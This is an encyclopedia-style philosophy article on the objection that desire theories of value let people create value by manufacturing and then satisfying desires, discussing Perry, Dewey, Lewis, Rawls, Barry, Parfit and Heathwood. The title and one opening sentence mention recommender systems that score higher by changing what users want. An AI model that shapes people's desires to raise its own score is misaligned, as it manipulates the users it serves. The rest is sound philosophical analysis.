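# Creating desires in order to satisfy them: the objection to desire theories of value, and AI systems that gain by changing what people want

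## The claim that whatever is desired has value, and the objection from created desires

Theory of value is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes something good or bad. One long-standing view is that things are good because people want them, so a world in which nobody wanted anything would contain nothing good. Philosophers have used this idea to explain both value in general and well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Economists use a closely related idea when they judge how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. All these theories face a difficulty because people can create desires as well as satisfy them. If a salesman talks a customer into wanting something and then sells it to her, the theories seem to imply that he has added to the good in the world and could add more by doing the same thing again. Many people find that absurd.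 The difficulty also arises in practice with recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts each user sees, because these systems can score higher by changing what their users want.

### Perry's definition of value

Ralph Barton Perry (1876–1957), who taught philosophy at Harvard, gave the plainest statement of the view. According to *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the opening chapter of his *Realms of Value* (1954), a thing has value "when it is the object of an interest — any interest". On this definition, peace is valuable because people take an interest in it, whether for its own sake or for what it leads to. Perry is proposing what the word "value" should mean, because he thinks people use it in too many ways for it to have a single established meaning. He defends his definition on the grounds that it fits existing usage, avoids circularity and contradiction,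 and can be used to describe institutions such as law, art and religion.

Perry uses "interest" as a technical term for any way of being for or against something, including liking, loving, hoping, desiring and their opposites. Hatred of a thing is therefore a negative interest in it, and the opposite of interest is indifference. Attention alone is not an interest, since people may turn towards a sudden noise without caring about it. An interest also need not be self-interested. A nurse who hopes that her patient will recover has an interest in the recovery, just as she has one in being paid. People show an interest in their behaviour when they expect a certain outcome and, because of that expectation, act to bring it about or prevent it.

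Perry means "any" literally. He holds that an addict's craving gives the drug positive value, although the craving itself has negative value from the standpoint of other interests, such as the interest in health. Most people would call the drug bad because the craving is bad, and a critic can then say that only good interests confer value, which would make the definition circular. Perry replies that a thing can be both good and bad in relation to different interests, just as it can be above one thing and below another. He also holds that if anybody wants a thing, an observer who does not want it must still call it good.

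Perry had held some version of this view for decades. In *The Moral Economy* (1909) he defined goodness as the fulfilment of interest, and in *The Definition of Value* (1914) he wrote that to like or dislike an object "is to create that object's value". He knew that some readers thought this made value "too promiscuous" and wanted a way of telling higher satisfactions from lower. He answered that the higher ones are simply larger. An organised life is better than a series of indulged impulses because it fulfils more interests, and fulfilment as such is good, "and therefore the more the better". He later worked out fuller standards for ranking interests, but the two claims from 1914, that liking creates value and that more fulfilment is better, are enough to raise the objection.

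### Desire, satisfaction and well-being

Later writers mostly speak of desires and preferences. A desire is an attitude towards a state of affairs: to want a dog is to want it to be the case that one has a dog. A preference is comparative, as when someone favours tea over coffee. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, gives the usual definition of satisfaction: a person's desire is satisfied if what she desires is the case, and frustrated if it is not. Satisfaction is therefore not a feeling. A father who wants his daughter to be happy abroad has his desire satisfied if she is happy, even if he never hears of it. A man who wants his savings to be safe, and wrongly believes they are, may feel content even though his desire is frustrated. Perry likewise distinguished liking from pleasure, because people try to get and keep many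 things besides pleasant states, occasionally even pain.

The value of an object also differs from the well-being of the person who desires it. On Perry's definition, the patient's recovery has value because the nurse hopes for it. It is a separate question whether the recovery makes the nurse's own life go better, and many would say it does so only a little or not at all. A theory of well-being has to settle that question, but Perry's definition leaves it open, so someone could accept the definition and reject every desire theory of well-being.

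### The objection in numbered steps

The objection runs as follows.

1. A thing has value because someone desires it; or, in the later version, there is value whenever someone desires a thing and gets it.
2. People can produce desires at will, in themselves and in others.
3. A desire that somebody produced gives value just as any other desire does.
4. So people can create value without limit, by producing desires and supplying what those desires are for.
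5. That is absurd.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction. Perry himself took up different objections: that "good" only expresses emotion, that nobody can define value, and that his own definition is circular, contradictory or relativist. Another article, *Real and Apparent Value*, says a chief complaint against interest theories is that they miss the difference between what is valuable and what only seems so.

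The nearest early critic is the economist Frank Knight, who complained in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922) that economists treat wants as fixed facts to reason from, even though business produces wants as well as goods. He borrowed the economist J. M. Clark's remark that one department of a firm supplies the desires and the other departments supply what will satisfy them. In a footnote, he cited *The Moral Economy* as an example of ethics that is really an enlarged economics. But Knight's conclusion differed from step 4. He reasoned that if the good is satisfaction, the best wants are the smallest and the easiest to appease, and manufacturing new ones is a mistake. He thought this was also untrue to life, because what people chiefly want is "more, and better wants".

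Philosophers have attacked every step of the argument. Those who think that some things are good regardless of anyone's attitude to them reject premise 1. Others accept a link between desire and value but read the premise more narrowly. Satisfying a desire may be good only in the sense that it is better than leaving that desire frustrated. The argument requires the stronger claim that having a satisfied desire is better than never having had the desire. This claim holds on the proactive view of well-being, on which a new desire that is satisfied is itself a benefit, but not on the reactive view, on which a person benefits only when desires she already has are satisfied.

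Premise 2 is too strong, since nobody can make another person want just anything, and plenty of advertising fails. But the objection needs only the weaker premise that people can sometimes produce desires easily enough to be worth the trouble. Perry partly supports this premise in *Economy and Economics*, a later chapter of *Realms of Value*, where he grants that a person may want a thing because others want or admire it. Anyone who can make an object look popular can then make some people want it. Doubts about premise 2 therefore limit the scale of the problem but don't affect the principle.

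Anyone who thinks the history of a desire matters, so that a want implanted by manipulation gives less value or none, would naturally reject premise 3. Perry cannot use this reply, because his definition covers any interest, and his 1914 paper lists acquired interests beside original ones among those that make things valuable. He can instead dispute the words "without limit" in step 4. New interests compete with old ones for time and goods, and some, like the addict's craving, do damage that outweighs the value they add. That seems right, but it doesn't address the harmless case of a manufactured want that conflicts with no other and is easy to satisfy.

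A defender of the claim can accept the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. Music teachers create desires and help to satisfy them, and people usually count them as benefactors. *The Moral Economy* itself discusses the growth of new interests under the heading of good-will. But this reply implies that someone who creates and meets a demand for a pointless gadget does the same kind of thing as the music teacher, and any distinction between them must rest on something other than the fact that a desire is satisfied.

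### Wanting a thing and getting it

Premise 1 has two versions because interest theorists have disagreed about whether someone must obtain a desired thing for it to have value. As *Realms of Value* words it, a thing gains value as soon as someone takes an interest in it, even if nobody ever obtains it. Perry defends this in the book's third chapter, *The Object of Interest*. He argues that hunger is an interest in food, not in ending hunger. If every interest were an interest in its own fulfilment, it would require a further interest in the fulfilment of that one, and so on for ever. He also denies that the object of an interest is the finished result. The builder's interest gives a house value "only so long as it is as yet a project unachieved". Once the house is built, it loses that source of value, though people who enjoy living there provide another.

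The objection to this version doesn't need a supplier who satisfies the desire. Suppose a politician persuades a town to want a bridge that nobody will ever build. The bridge, as a project, already has value, because creating the desire was enough to give it value. Taken literally, Perry's remark about the house also implies that building the bridge would end the value that the campaign had given it. Step 4 is therefore easier to reach, but step 5 loses some of its force. For Perry, to say that the bridge has value is to report that people are for it. That report can be true even if nobody is better off, and it gives no one a reason to run such campaigns. The result is absurd only if we add the claim that value, so defined, is something to increase.

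Perry's earlier formula, that value consists in the fulfilment of interest, is closer to the later theories. It implies that creating a desire produces value only if the desire is then fulfilled. Perry wrote in 1914 that a man who seeks wealth attains the good he is seeking only by becoming wealthy, although he may enjoy the prospect in the meantime.

Modern desire theories of well-being also require that the desired thing come about, but they disagree about which thing is good. Van Weelden imagines a woman, Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner and does. On what he calls the object view, the good thing for her is the meeting, and her desire explains why it is good without being part of it. On the "combo" view, the good thing is the whole made up of her desire and the meeting. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, had debated the same two readings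 of preference utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much preference satisfaction as they can. Rabinowicz favored the object reading and Österberg the combination. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Hedonism, Preferentialism, and Value Bearers*, speaks as Perry did when he initially takes preferentialism to be the view that the objects of preferences are what has value for its own sake.

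The combo view is the more vulnerable of the two to this objection. If satisfied desires are themselves good, then anyone who creates a desire and satisfies it has created something good. Van Weelden points out that, on this view, the combination of wanting to meet Shatner and meeting him is good for Evangeline even if she cares only about meeting him and is indifferent to the combination. He counts this against the combo view, because the appeal of desire theories was supposed to be that what matters to a person determines what is good for her.

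The object view still faces the objection. Van Weelden allows that the two views may agree completely about how well off anyone is, with each satisfied desire raising a person's well-being by the same amount on both. If they do, giving Evangeline a new desire and satisfying it raises her well-being on either view, which is enough for the objection to apply.

### Adding, replacing and strengthening desires

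The phrase "creating desires" covers several changes. One is adding a desire. A man who has always drunk instant coffee goes to a free tasting, comes to want good espresso, and buys it every morning, while his other desires stay the same. Another is replacing a desire with one that is easier to satisfy. A customer comes in for a red coat that has sold out, decides she wants a blue one instead, which the shop has dozens of, and leaves happy with it. A third is strengthening an existing desire. A boy mildly wants to see a film, watches trailers until he is desperate to go, and then sees the film he would have seen anyway.

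Some simple bookkeeping brings out the difference. Give each desire a number for its strength, and suppose that a person's well-being, W, is

W = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires).

Adding a satisfied desire of strength 3 raises W by 3. Strengthening a satisfied desire from 3 to 5 raises it by 2. Replacing a frustrated desire of strength 3 with a satisfied one of the same strength raises it by 6, because this removes a loss of 3 and adds a gain of 3. Removing the frustrated desire without replacing it would raise W by only 3. On this way of counting, a shop that has run out of red coats can do as much for a customer who wants one by replacing her desire with one it can satisfy as by finding her a red coat.

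The sum also shows how Knight could reach a conclusion so different from step 4. Where the means to satisfy new wants are plentiful, W rises as people acquire more wants. Where the means are short, W rises as people come to want less, or want what is easier to get. A theory can also answer the objection for added desires and still face it for replaced ones. Someone who counted only frustrated desires would find no gain in the new taste for espresso or in the boy's excitement, but would still find one in the switch from red to blue.

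Replacing desires also raises a problem of measurement. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that changes in preference pose a serious problem for any measure of welfare by preference satisfaction, even one that includes "extended" preferences, such as preferences about what sort of preferences to have. Before she entered the shop, the customer might have preferred to go home without a coat, still wanting the red one, rather than let a salesman change her mind. Afterwards she is glad that he did. The change is a loss by her earlier preferences and a gain by her later ones, and the instruction to satisfy her preferences does not settle which to use.

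## How Perry, Dewey and Lewis tell better changes of interest from worse

Someone who holds that every object of interest has value still needs a way to say that music lessons are better than a gadget. Perry addresses this problem in *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, the fourth chapter of *Realms of Value*. He thinks people usually go wrong by making their own taste the standard. A connoisseur may condemn a popular tune, but the person who likes the tune has as much right to condemn the connoisseur's taste. Perry also denies that things wanted for their own sake rank above things wanted as means, since people both eat to live and live to eat. On his theory, one thing can be better than another only because the interest in it is greater in some respect.

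### Seven ways of comparing interests

Perry names seven such respects, and they differ in what they allow anyone to compare.

| Standard | What makes an interest greater | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The person ranks its object higher | Objects of one interest |
| Intensity | The person feels it more keenly | Objects or phases of one interest |
| Strength | It wins out over the person's other interests | Interests of one person |
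| Duration | It lasts longer or recurs more often | Any interests, in this respect only |
| Number | There are more interests on its side | Any groups of interests, in this respect only |
| Enlightenment | It rests on more knowledge and less error | Any interests, in this respect only |
| Inclusiveness | It contains the other and something more | A whole and its parts, in all respects |

Preferences can be compared between people to a limited extent. If two people both prefer Titian to Picasso, we can say that Titian is widely preferred, provided both are judging as art lovers, not collectors. The intensity of an interest explains why food gains value as hunger grows, but it is a poor guide for comparing different people's interests, because a reserved mourner may grieve as deeply as one who weeps openly.

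By the strength of an interest, Perry means its priority over the same person's other interests. Each person has a limited supply of energy, and when two interests compete for it, the stronger is the one that gets it. Perry does not mean physical force, since an elephant's weakest interest would then be stronger than a human being's strongest. His standard can't show that one person's interest is stronger than another's, except in the sense that an interest in drink, for example, tends to take priority over the first person's other interests but not over the second's.

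Duration, number and enlightenment can be used to compare different people's interests, but each compares them in only one respect. There is more suffering when a whole city is bombed than when one person is hurt, yet Perry denies that the population therefore "suffers more" in any other sense. A government that wants territory because it expects power from it has a less enlightened interest if the expectation is false, but that doesn't settle whether the interest is worse on the whole. Perry's remark that the wolf is no less intelligent than the sheep suggests that a harmful interest can be as enlightened as the interest it harms.

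Perry objects to combining the scores, for instance by multiplying intensity by duration, because this requires a rate of exchange. Someone would have to decide how many weeks of mild interest are worth a day of passion, and he says any answer is either arbitrary or reflects some further interest that this person has brought in. Inclusiveness avoids the problem, because a group of interests that contains everything in another group and more is greater however anyone measures it.

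Perry's argument supports using inclusiveness to rank two totals of interests only when one contains the other, though he describes the comparison as one between "any interests in all respects". Suppose a man's interests are chess and gardening. If he adds singing, the new total contains the old one, so it is greater. If he instead replaces gardening with singing, neither total contains the other, and inclusiveness cannot rank them. The other six standards do not rank totals.

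### How interests change

Perry thought that interests change all the time and from many causes, which he had examined in two chapters of *General Theory of Value* (1926). Some changes begin with learning. A person who hears more music may come to like more kinds of it or settle into liking one kind. Other changes work by association. Someone who hates a man may come to hate his family, even if they are innocent, and love can spread this way too.

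Perry gives special weight to the change from means to end. People do something for its result, and after enough repetition or effort they come to care about the activity itself. He cites a chimpanzee that learned to use poker chips to get food from a vending machine. It would then work for chips and hoard them even when the machine was unavailable. Perry reports that psychologists tend to think most adult interests arose this way.

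Interests also pass from one person to another. People who see fear or rage in others tend to feel it themselves, and the feeling grows as more people share it. People can cause this on purpose. Perry observes that a persuasive speaker displays the attitude he wants others to adopt, so he must be wholehearted or at least seem so.

Perry's account bears on the objection because he does not treat every new interest as a gain. He says that whether a change is for the better "can be determined only by the application of criteria of rank or gradation". A change is for the better when a man who learned a craft to get ahead comes to delight in it, and for the worse when a public servant's ambition drives out his wish to serve.

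Perry's examples do not fit his principle neatly. He says that an artist who loses his devotion to art because of money has been degraded "judged by aesthetic standards", but aesthetic standards are not on his list of seven. They are the standards of one interest among others, and Perry has just said that no one interest has final authority over another. To condemn the artist's change by his own theory, Perry would have to show that the artist's interests as a whole are now smaller or conflict more.

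### A craze started by advertising

Take a woman called Nora, who had never thought about yo-yos until a toy company put up posters of adults doing tricks with them. She wants one, buys it for five dollars and practises happily in her lunch break. By autumn she will have lost interest and put it in a drawer.

Three of the standards do little to show whether the craze is an improvement. Preference shows that Nora would rather have a red yo-yo than a green one. Intensity shows that she is keener this week than last. Strength shows that she practises when she could be reading, but Perry warns in the next chapter, *Modes of Interest*, that overruling another interest does not make an interest "superior".

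Judging interests by how long they last seems to count against fads, but it can also favour interests that aren't admirable. Like the builder's interest in the house, Nora's wish to own a yo-yo ends once it is satisfied, though she still enjoys playing with it. If the company had instead made her want every new colour it released, her interest might have lasted for years, and by duration alone this endless craving would be better than the wish for a single yo-yo. Perry would subtract the impatience and disappointment that come with a long pursuit, but that works only if Nora is sometimes impatient or disappointed.

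Whether her desire is enlightened depends on what the posters led her to expect. She was probably wrong if she thought that a yo-yo would make her popular, but right if she expected a toy that is fun to play with. An honest advertisement can therefore create a desire that doesn't rest on a mistake. Counting interests favours the company, since a million customers have a million new interests, but Perry says that the number of interests proves nothing about totals.

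Perry's remaining standard is inclusiveness. Suppose that Nora used to spend her lunch breaks staring at the wall. Her new interest in yo-yos adds to her old interests without replacing any, so the new total is greater. Suppose instead that she used to read novels and has stopped. Neither total contains the other, so Perry cannot call the change a gain or a loss, though people who think novels are better than yo-yos would call it a loss.

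Perry's account of change suggests that the idle lunch break is the less common case. As one interest grows, he writes, others tend to weaken, "as though there were a limited fund of interest to be divided". In *The Interpretation of Moral Concepts* he adds that this is true of all a person's interests, including those in truth and beauty. Even if Nora still reads a little, her interest in novels is weaker than it was, so her old total is not simply part of the new one. The same reasoning applies to the customer who came in for a red coat and left wanting a blue one. That switch greatly increased the sum of satisfied and frustrated desires, but it is not a gain in inclusiveness, because one desire replaced another.

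Perry also tests interests for conflict. He defines the moral good as "harmonious happiness", a condition in which a person's interests support one another or at least do not interfere. An object is morally good when other interests support the interest in it. The yo-yo craze would fail this test if Nora spent her rent on yo-yos. It would also fail if it set her against other people, because Perry applies the same test to a society. New interests always carry some risk of conflict. Perry takes the complaint that progress doesn't make people happier to mean that progress brings new interests, which people then have to reconcile with their old ones.

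A critic may reply that the posters never led Nora to consider her other interests. Perry makes a similar point about propaganda in *The Meaning of Morality*. The unscrupulous propagandist avoids making people think. He isolates one part of a person and works on that, so that it would be more accurate to say "it agrees" than "you agree". Perry is writing about opinions and attitudes, but the point carries over to wants. A poster that plays on a passing impulse gives Nora a desire she has not yet weighed against her other interests. But the complaint no longer applies if she thinks it over that evening and finds nothing against the desire. Her interests have then been able to influence her decision, which is Perry's standard for the personal will.

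Perry can therefore reject many crazes because of what they displace or damage, but not the harmless craze that fills an idle half-hour. By his only standard for ranking totals, that craze makes things better, and the company that started it has benefited Nora slightly.

Perry would probably accept this. He says that morality exists for the sake of "the abundant life", and he counts an increase in interests as part of a good life. He can also explain why a music teacher usually does more good than the toy company. An interest in music tends to last and to lead to other interests, and two people can admire the same performance without taking anything from each other. But this is a difference of degree that depends on how things turn out. Perry notes that people come to enjoy skills for their own sake, so Nora may end up caring about yo-yo tricks much as a juggler cares about juggling.

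### Dewey on the desired and the desirable

John Dewey (1859–1952), the American pragmatist, made the outcome of a desire central to its value. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* lists him with Perry among the Americans who took up general value theory around the time of the First World War. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey agreed that there would be no values if nobody wanted or cared about anything, but he denied that wanting something is enough to make it valuable.

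Dewey thinks people form desires when something is lacking or in the way, not when things are going smoothly. Unlike a bare impulse, a desire includes an idea of what would put matters right, which Dewey calls an end-in-view. This idea can be good or bad. For example, a doctor who wants to restore a patient's health has to find out what is wrong before he can know what to aim at, and he may have to change his aim when he learns what a treatment would do. Dewey therefore distinguishes prizing a thing, which is caring about it, from appraising it, which is judging it by what it would take to get it and what would follow.

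For Dewey, a thing is desired if somebody wants it and desirable if the want stands up to that kind of appraisal. He thought the standard came from within experience. People learn to draw the distinction because acting on wants they haven't examined so often turns out badly.

Dewey illustrates the point with Charles Lamb's comic essay about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people discover they like the taste of the meat, and they keep burning down houses to get more. The pork is as tasty as they think, but nobody who considered the loss of the house would find the meal worth having. He concludes that people cannot judge how good an end is before considering the means to it.

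Dewey's account lets us reject many created desires. An advertisement may make people want to whiten healthy teeth by persuading them that something is wrong with their teeth. Anyone who looks into it finds that nothing was wrong, so the reason for wanting the whitening is gone. Perry's definition gives the whitening value as long as people want it, but on Dewey's account we can say they were wrong to want it.

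Suppose Nora appraises her desire. She knows that the posters caused it, what a yo-yo costs, how she will use it and that she will be bored with it by autumn, and she still wants one. Her desire passes Dewey's test, so the yo-yo is desirable, and the company made it desirable by creating her desire. The company could do the same with other customers if it created only desires that survive appraisal. Dewey's test makes the company's task harder, but it does not stop the argument.

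Dewey could re-examine the lack that the desire was supposed to meet. If Nora was bored at lunch, the company helped with a problem she already had. If she was content, the posters created the lack, and buying the yo-yo only put her back where she was. This would answer the objection, but it would also imply that a music teacher does nothing for a pupil who was content without music. Dewey could hardly accept that, because he wrote in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) that growth itself is the only moral end. A person who learns an instrument has grown, and so, modestly, has a person who learns yo-yo tricks.

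Perry's more general complaint was that the Socratic tradition and the pragmatists, as he read them, counted only how well informed an interest is. He accepted that better-informed interests are better in that respect, but evildoers often know exactly what they want and how to get it. Dewey would say that they have left out the consequences for other people. But a consequence counts against a desire only if somebody cares about it, and what people care about can change too. If years of advertising have taught Nora to care about keeping up with crazes, she will appraise the yo-yo more favourably because it is a craze. Dewey accepted that every appraisal relies on other things that people already prize, and held that they can examine those in turn, but they cannot examine all of them at once.

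### Lewis on experienced satisfaction

C. I. Lewis (1883–1964), who taught at Harvard with Perry, located value in experience rather than desire. According to *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the only thing good in itself is experience that the person having it finds good. Lewis calls this satisfaction, by which he means something wider than pleasure. Objects are good because they can lead to such experience. A painting can do so directly, when someone looks at it, and a paintbrush by helping to produce the painting.

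On Lewis's account, most statements about value are predictions. When a man says that a job would be good for him, he is predicting what it would be like to have it, and he may be wrong. The only thing he can't be wrong about in this way is the satisfaction he feels at the moment. His desire for the job is at best evidence that it would be good for him. If he gets it after ten years of trying and finds it dreary, he has what he wanted but has gained nothing, unless the job leads to something else he enjoys. Perry knew that wealth and power often lose their charm once people have them. But on his definition they had value while people wanted them, whereas on Lewis's account those people had misjudged their value.

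Perry also thought it was a mistake to equate what is good in itself with what people immediately feel to be good. In *Modes of Interest* he argues that all knowledge of value is fallible to some degree, and that we can detect a person's interest as directly by observing their behavior as they can by feeling it. He had another objection to Lewis, whom he names among the writers who use preference as their only standard. Perry thought this leads easily to the view that all comparisons of value depend on the preferences of whoever is judging.

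Created desires for things that disappoint are an easy case for Lewis's account. A company that talks people into buying dull toys has added nothing of value, however many it sells. Nora's yo-yo is different because she enjoys it. Her enjoyment is good in itself on this theory, and it would not have happened without the posters.

Whether that is absurd depends on what the desire contributed to her enjoyment. If she would have had as much fun had a colleague handed her a yo-yo, then the posters did what a guidebook does when it sends a traveller to a fine view, and few people would find it strange to call that a benefit. But if most of the fun lies in having what everybody wants this summer, then she enjoys the yo-yo mostly because the company made her and others want it. Her satisfaction is just as real, so Lewis has to count it, and the objection still applies as long as the company creates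 desires that people enjoy satisfying.

Lewis thought that an experience has value both on its own and for what it contributes to a whole life. He also thought that a reasonable person cares about later experience as well as present experience. Nora can therefore ask whether a summer of yo-yo tricks fits well into her life. The answer would count against the craze if she were going to regret it, but she isn't.

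Basing value on experience also has a drawback for anyone drawn to desire theories. On Lewis's account, the father who wants his daughter living abroad to be happy gains nothing from her happiness until it affects his experience, while a false report that she is happy could do him good at once.

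## Whether a new desire that is satisfied makes a person better off

Perry, Dewey and Lewis can each fault many created desires, but all three have to count Nora's harmless yo-yo craze as a small gain. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that desire theories of well-being had a much worse consequence. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, he discusses utilitarians who compare how well off people are by supposing that everyone shares one overall ranking of situations. A situation includes what the person in it is like, including her abilities and desires, so she can move up the ranking by changing what she desires. Rawls calls people who see themselves in this way "bare persons". They would take up any new aim, and give up any attachment or loyalty, whenever this promised more satisfaction overall.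 A bare person who longed to be a solo violinist but wasn't good enough would be ready to long for something easier instead.

The political philosopher Brian Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that whether Rawls is right depends on what people mean when they call the satisfaction of desires good. If they mean that it is good to have as many satisfied desires as possible, then Rawls is right. But Barry thought it more plausible that it is good "for the wants that I actually have to be satisfied". He adapted a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. His version is "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

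Barry illustrates the point with a film comedy in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, and somebody else takes over his old life, including his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, because the songwriter had wanted to keep his own life and have hit songs in it.

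Goodin (1991) later discusses Barry's article in *Actual Preferences, Actual People* and objects to treating wants as if they had moral claims of their own. He argues that wants belong to people, and that utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about whether a new satisfied want makes its owner's life go better.

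Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls Rawls's reading of desire theories the proactive view and Barry's the reactive view. The two views differ on whether a new satisfied desire benefits a person directly. For example, a woman who takes up tennis may get fitter and make friends, which she already wanted, and both views can count these as benefits. They disagree about whether wanting to play tennis and then playing it is a further benefit.

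Hemmerich (2023) points out in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that many debates about desire theories rely only on the weaker claim that satisfying a desire is better than leaving it frustrated, which both sides accept. That claim doesn't settle whether it is good for people to form new desires, which they do all the time, often because they have satisfied old ones.

### A drug, a red tree and a pottery class

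The best-known case against the proactive view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. That will never happen, because he will give you as much of the drug as you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful either, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

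Parfit expects that you would turn the offer down, and that you would always regret the addiction if he went ahead anyway. But those wishes would probably be much weaker than the craving you would feel and immediately satisfy every morning. What Parfit calls a summative theory adds up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts the frustrated ones, so it implies that he has made your life better, which he finds implausible.

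Parfit shows that the theory can't be repaired by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire to be out of that state, but she would also prefer not to have that desire, since if she didn't mind the state it wouldn't be painful. The revised theory would ignore her desire, and so imply that great pain cannot be bad for her.

In "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels, 1998), the German philosopher Christoph Fehige gives an example that doesn't involve addiction. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Fehige asks whether we have really done her a favour.

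A desire theorist can set aside Kate's case more easily than the drug case, because her desire is not about her own life. Parfit would exclude it for that reason. He describes wanting a stranger to recover from an illness and never hearing that the stranger did, and he denies that the recovery makes his own life go better. But each injection happens to the person who wants it, so this restriction does not exclude the desire for the drug.

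Other, more ordinary cases suggest that satisfying a new desire can make a person better off. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) observes that we benefit people by introducing them to a food or hobby that they come to love and that has no bad side effects. Suppose a friend drags Lena to a pottery class, and within a month she looks forward to it all week. Her desire to make pots is as new as Kate's wish about the tree, and someone else caused it, yet the friend seems to have done her a kindness.

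But Lena also enjoys herself and learns a skill. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good could use her enjoyment, rather than her desires, to explain why she is better off. Parfit's case removes the pleasure, so it tests a desire theory more directly, but this also makes it so unlike ordinary life that people may not trust their reactions to it.

### Scoring the drug in numbers

Desire theorists disagree about how to judge how well a life is going from the particular desires in it, and Parfit's drug example shows how much this matters. Suppose that Ruth has ten equally strong desires, eight satisfied and two frustrated. One of the eight is to live free of addiction, which is her only desire about her life as a whole. Parfit then injects her with the drug. Over the next year she has 365 desires for the drug and satisfies them all, but her desire to be free of addiction is now frustrated.

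| Way of scoring | Before the injection | After a year on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 8 − 2 = 6 | 372 − 3 = 369 |
| Proportion satisfied | 8 out of 10, or 80% | 372 out of 375, or 99.2% |
| Desires about her life as a whole | Satisfied | Frustrated |

Counting Ruth's wish as stronger than a single craving changes these results only if it is far stronger. Suppose the wish has strength k and every other desire has strength 1. Her balance is then 5 + k before the injection and 370 − k after it, so the drug counts as an improvement only if k is less than 182.5. Her proportion of satisfied desires, weighted by strength, is (7 + k)/(9 + k) before and 372/(374 + k) after, so on this measure the drug counts as an improvement only if k is less than about 23.

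In these figures, each morning's craving counts as a new desire, while her wish counts as a single desire that lasts all year. If we scored the wish separately each day, a day on the drug would add 1 for the craving and turn a gain of k into a loss of k. The drug would then be an improvement only if the wish were less than half as strong as the craving. Parfit mentions that a theory might give more weight to desires that last longer, although he suspects this is a weakness. His example works with either way of scoring, because he describes the cravings as extremely strong and the wish as far weaker.

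Scoring by proportion can seriously overstate how well off someone is, though it may look like a compromise between the proactive and reactive views because someone whose desires are all satisfied gains nothing from acquiring and satisfying another. Hemmerich describes Anna, whose depression has taken away all her desires except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she does. Since she has satisfied 100% of her desires, she counts as being as well off as anyone can be, and better off than Ruth was before the injection.

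Parfit's own solution is to count only global desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Ruth would prefer not to become an addict, and if she became one, she would prefer to stop. Her cravings don't count on this theory because she has already taken them into account when forming that overall preference.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds this definition hard to apply. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires are bigger, yet this one wasn't about the whole of his life. If a desire about part of one's life is enough, Ruth's cravings count again, because this morning's injection is also a part of her life that she can consider as a whole.

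Parfit's theory stops small created desires from adding up to a benefit, but people can acquire global desires too, and satisfying those can still count as a benefit. The theory rejects the drug only because Ruth would prefer a life without it whether or not she became addicted. If the injection also made her glad to be an addict, she would prefer whichever life she was living. Parfit discusses a similar conflict, in which he can stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party and will be glad of his choice either way. He says that if he would be very glad to have stayed in and only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in gives him the better evening. By the same rule, the drug would make Ruth's life go better if it made her gladder to be addicted than she would otherwise have been to be free.

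### Heathwood's defence of the drug

Heathwood accepts the summative theory and denies that Parfit's drug case is a counterexample to it. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, know she was having it, go on wanting it while it happened, and get no pleasure from it. Parfit held that pleasant experiences are just those that people want while they are having them, so by his own account the injections must be pleasant.

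Heathwood also objects to the word "addictive". A standard psychology textbook defines addiction by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit has removed both from his example. The example is then much like introducing a friend to coffee, which she comes to crave and gets every morning. Ruth wishes she were not dependent on the drug, but Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best for her to lose the aversion, but if she can't, he sees no reason why it should outweigh pleasures she wants more strongly.

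That comparison is persuasive if Ruth merely dislikes the thought of depending on anything. It is less persuasive if independence is one of the things she has built her life around. In that case, Heathwood's only answer is that the cravings are stronger.

Heathwood has a separate answer for readers who insist that the injections give no pleasure. In his 2019 paper he distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants what she is genuinely attracted to. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, without caring about the sound or anything else that might come of it. That man has only a behavioural desire, and Heathwood thinks satisfying it does him no good. By the same reasoning, Ruth gains nothing if she takes her injection without being attracted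 to it, but if it really attracts her, she benefits, as in the coffee case.

This is a strong reply to Parfit, because the drug seems worthless mainly to people who picture Ruth joylessly injecting herself. The reply is weaker in Kate's case. The pill might make her find the idea of a red tree delightful, yet she may never learn what colour the tree is. Heathwood opposes limiting the theory to desires about one's own life, since he thinks it is good for a devoted fan when her team wins. He must therefore either find another way to explain why Kate gains nothing or accept that she gains something.

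### Continued life and the harm of new frustrated desires

Dietz gives three main reasons to find the proactive view attractive. One is that it fits cases like Lena's, as well as the related thought that a person who cares about almost nothing is missing something. Heathwood gives a similar example. He doesn't want to try an unfamiliar cuisine and prefers his usual food, though it barely excites him. He would love the new food if he tried it. If we judge by his current desires, the usual meal is better for him, which seems wrong.

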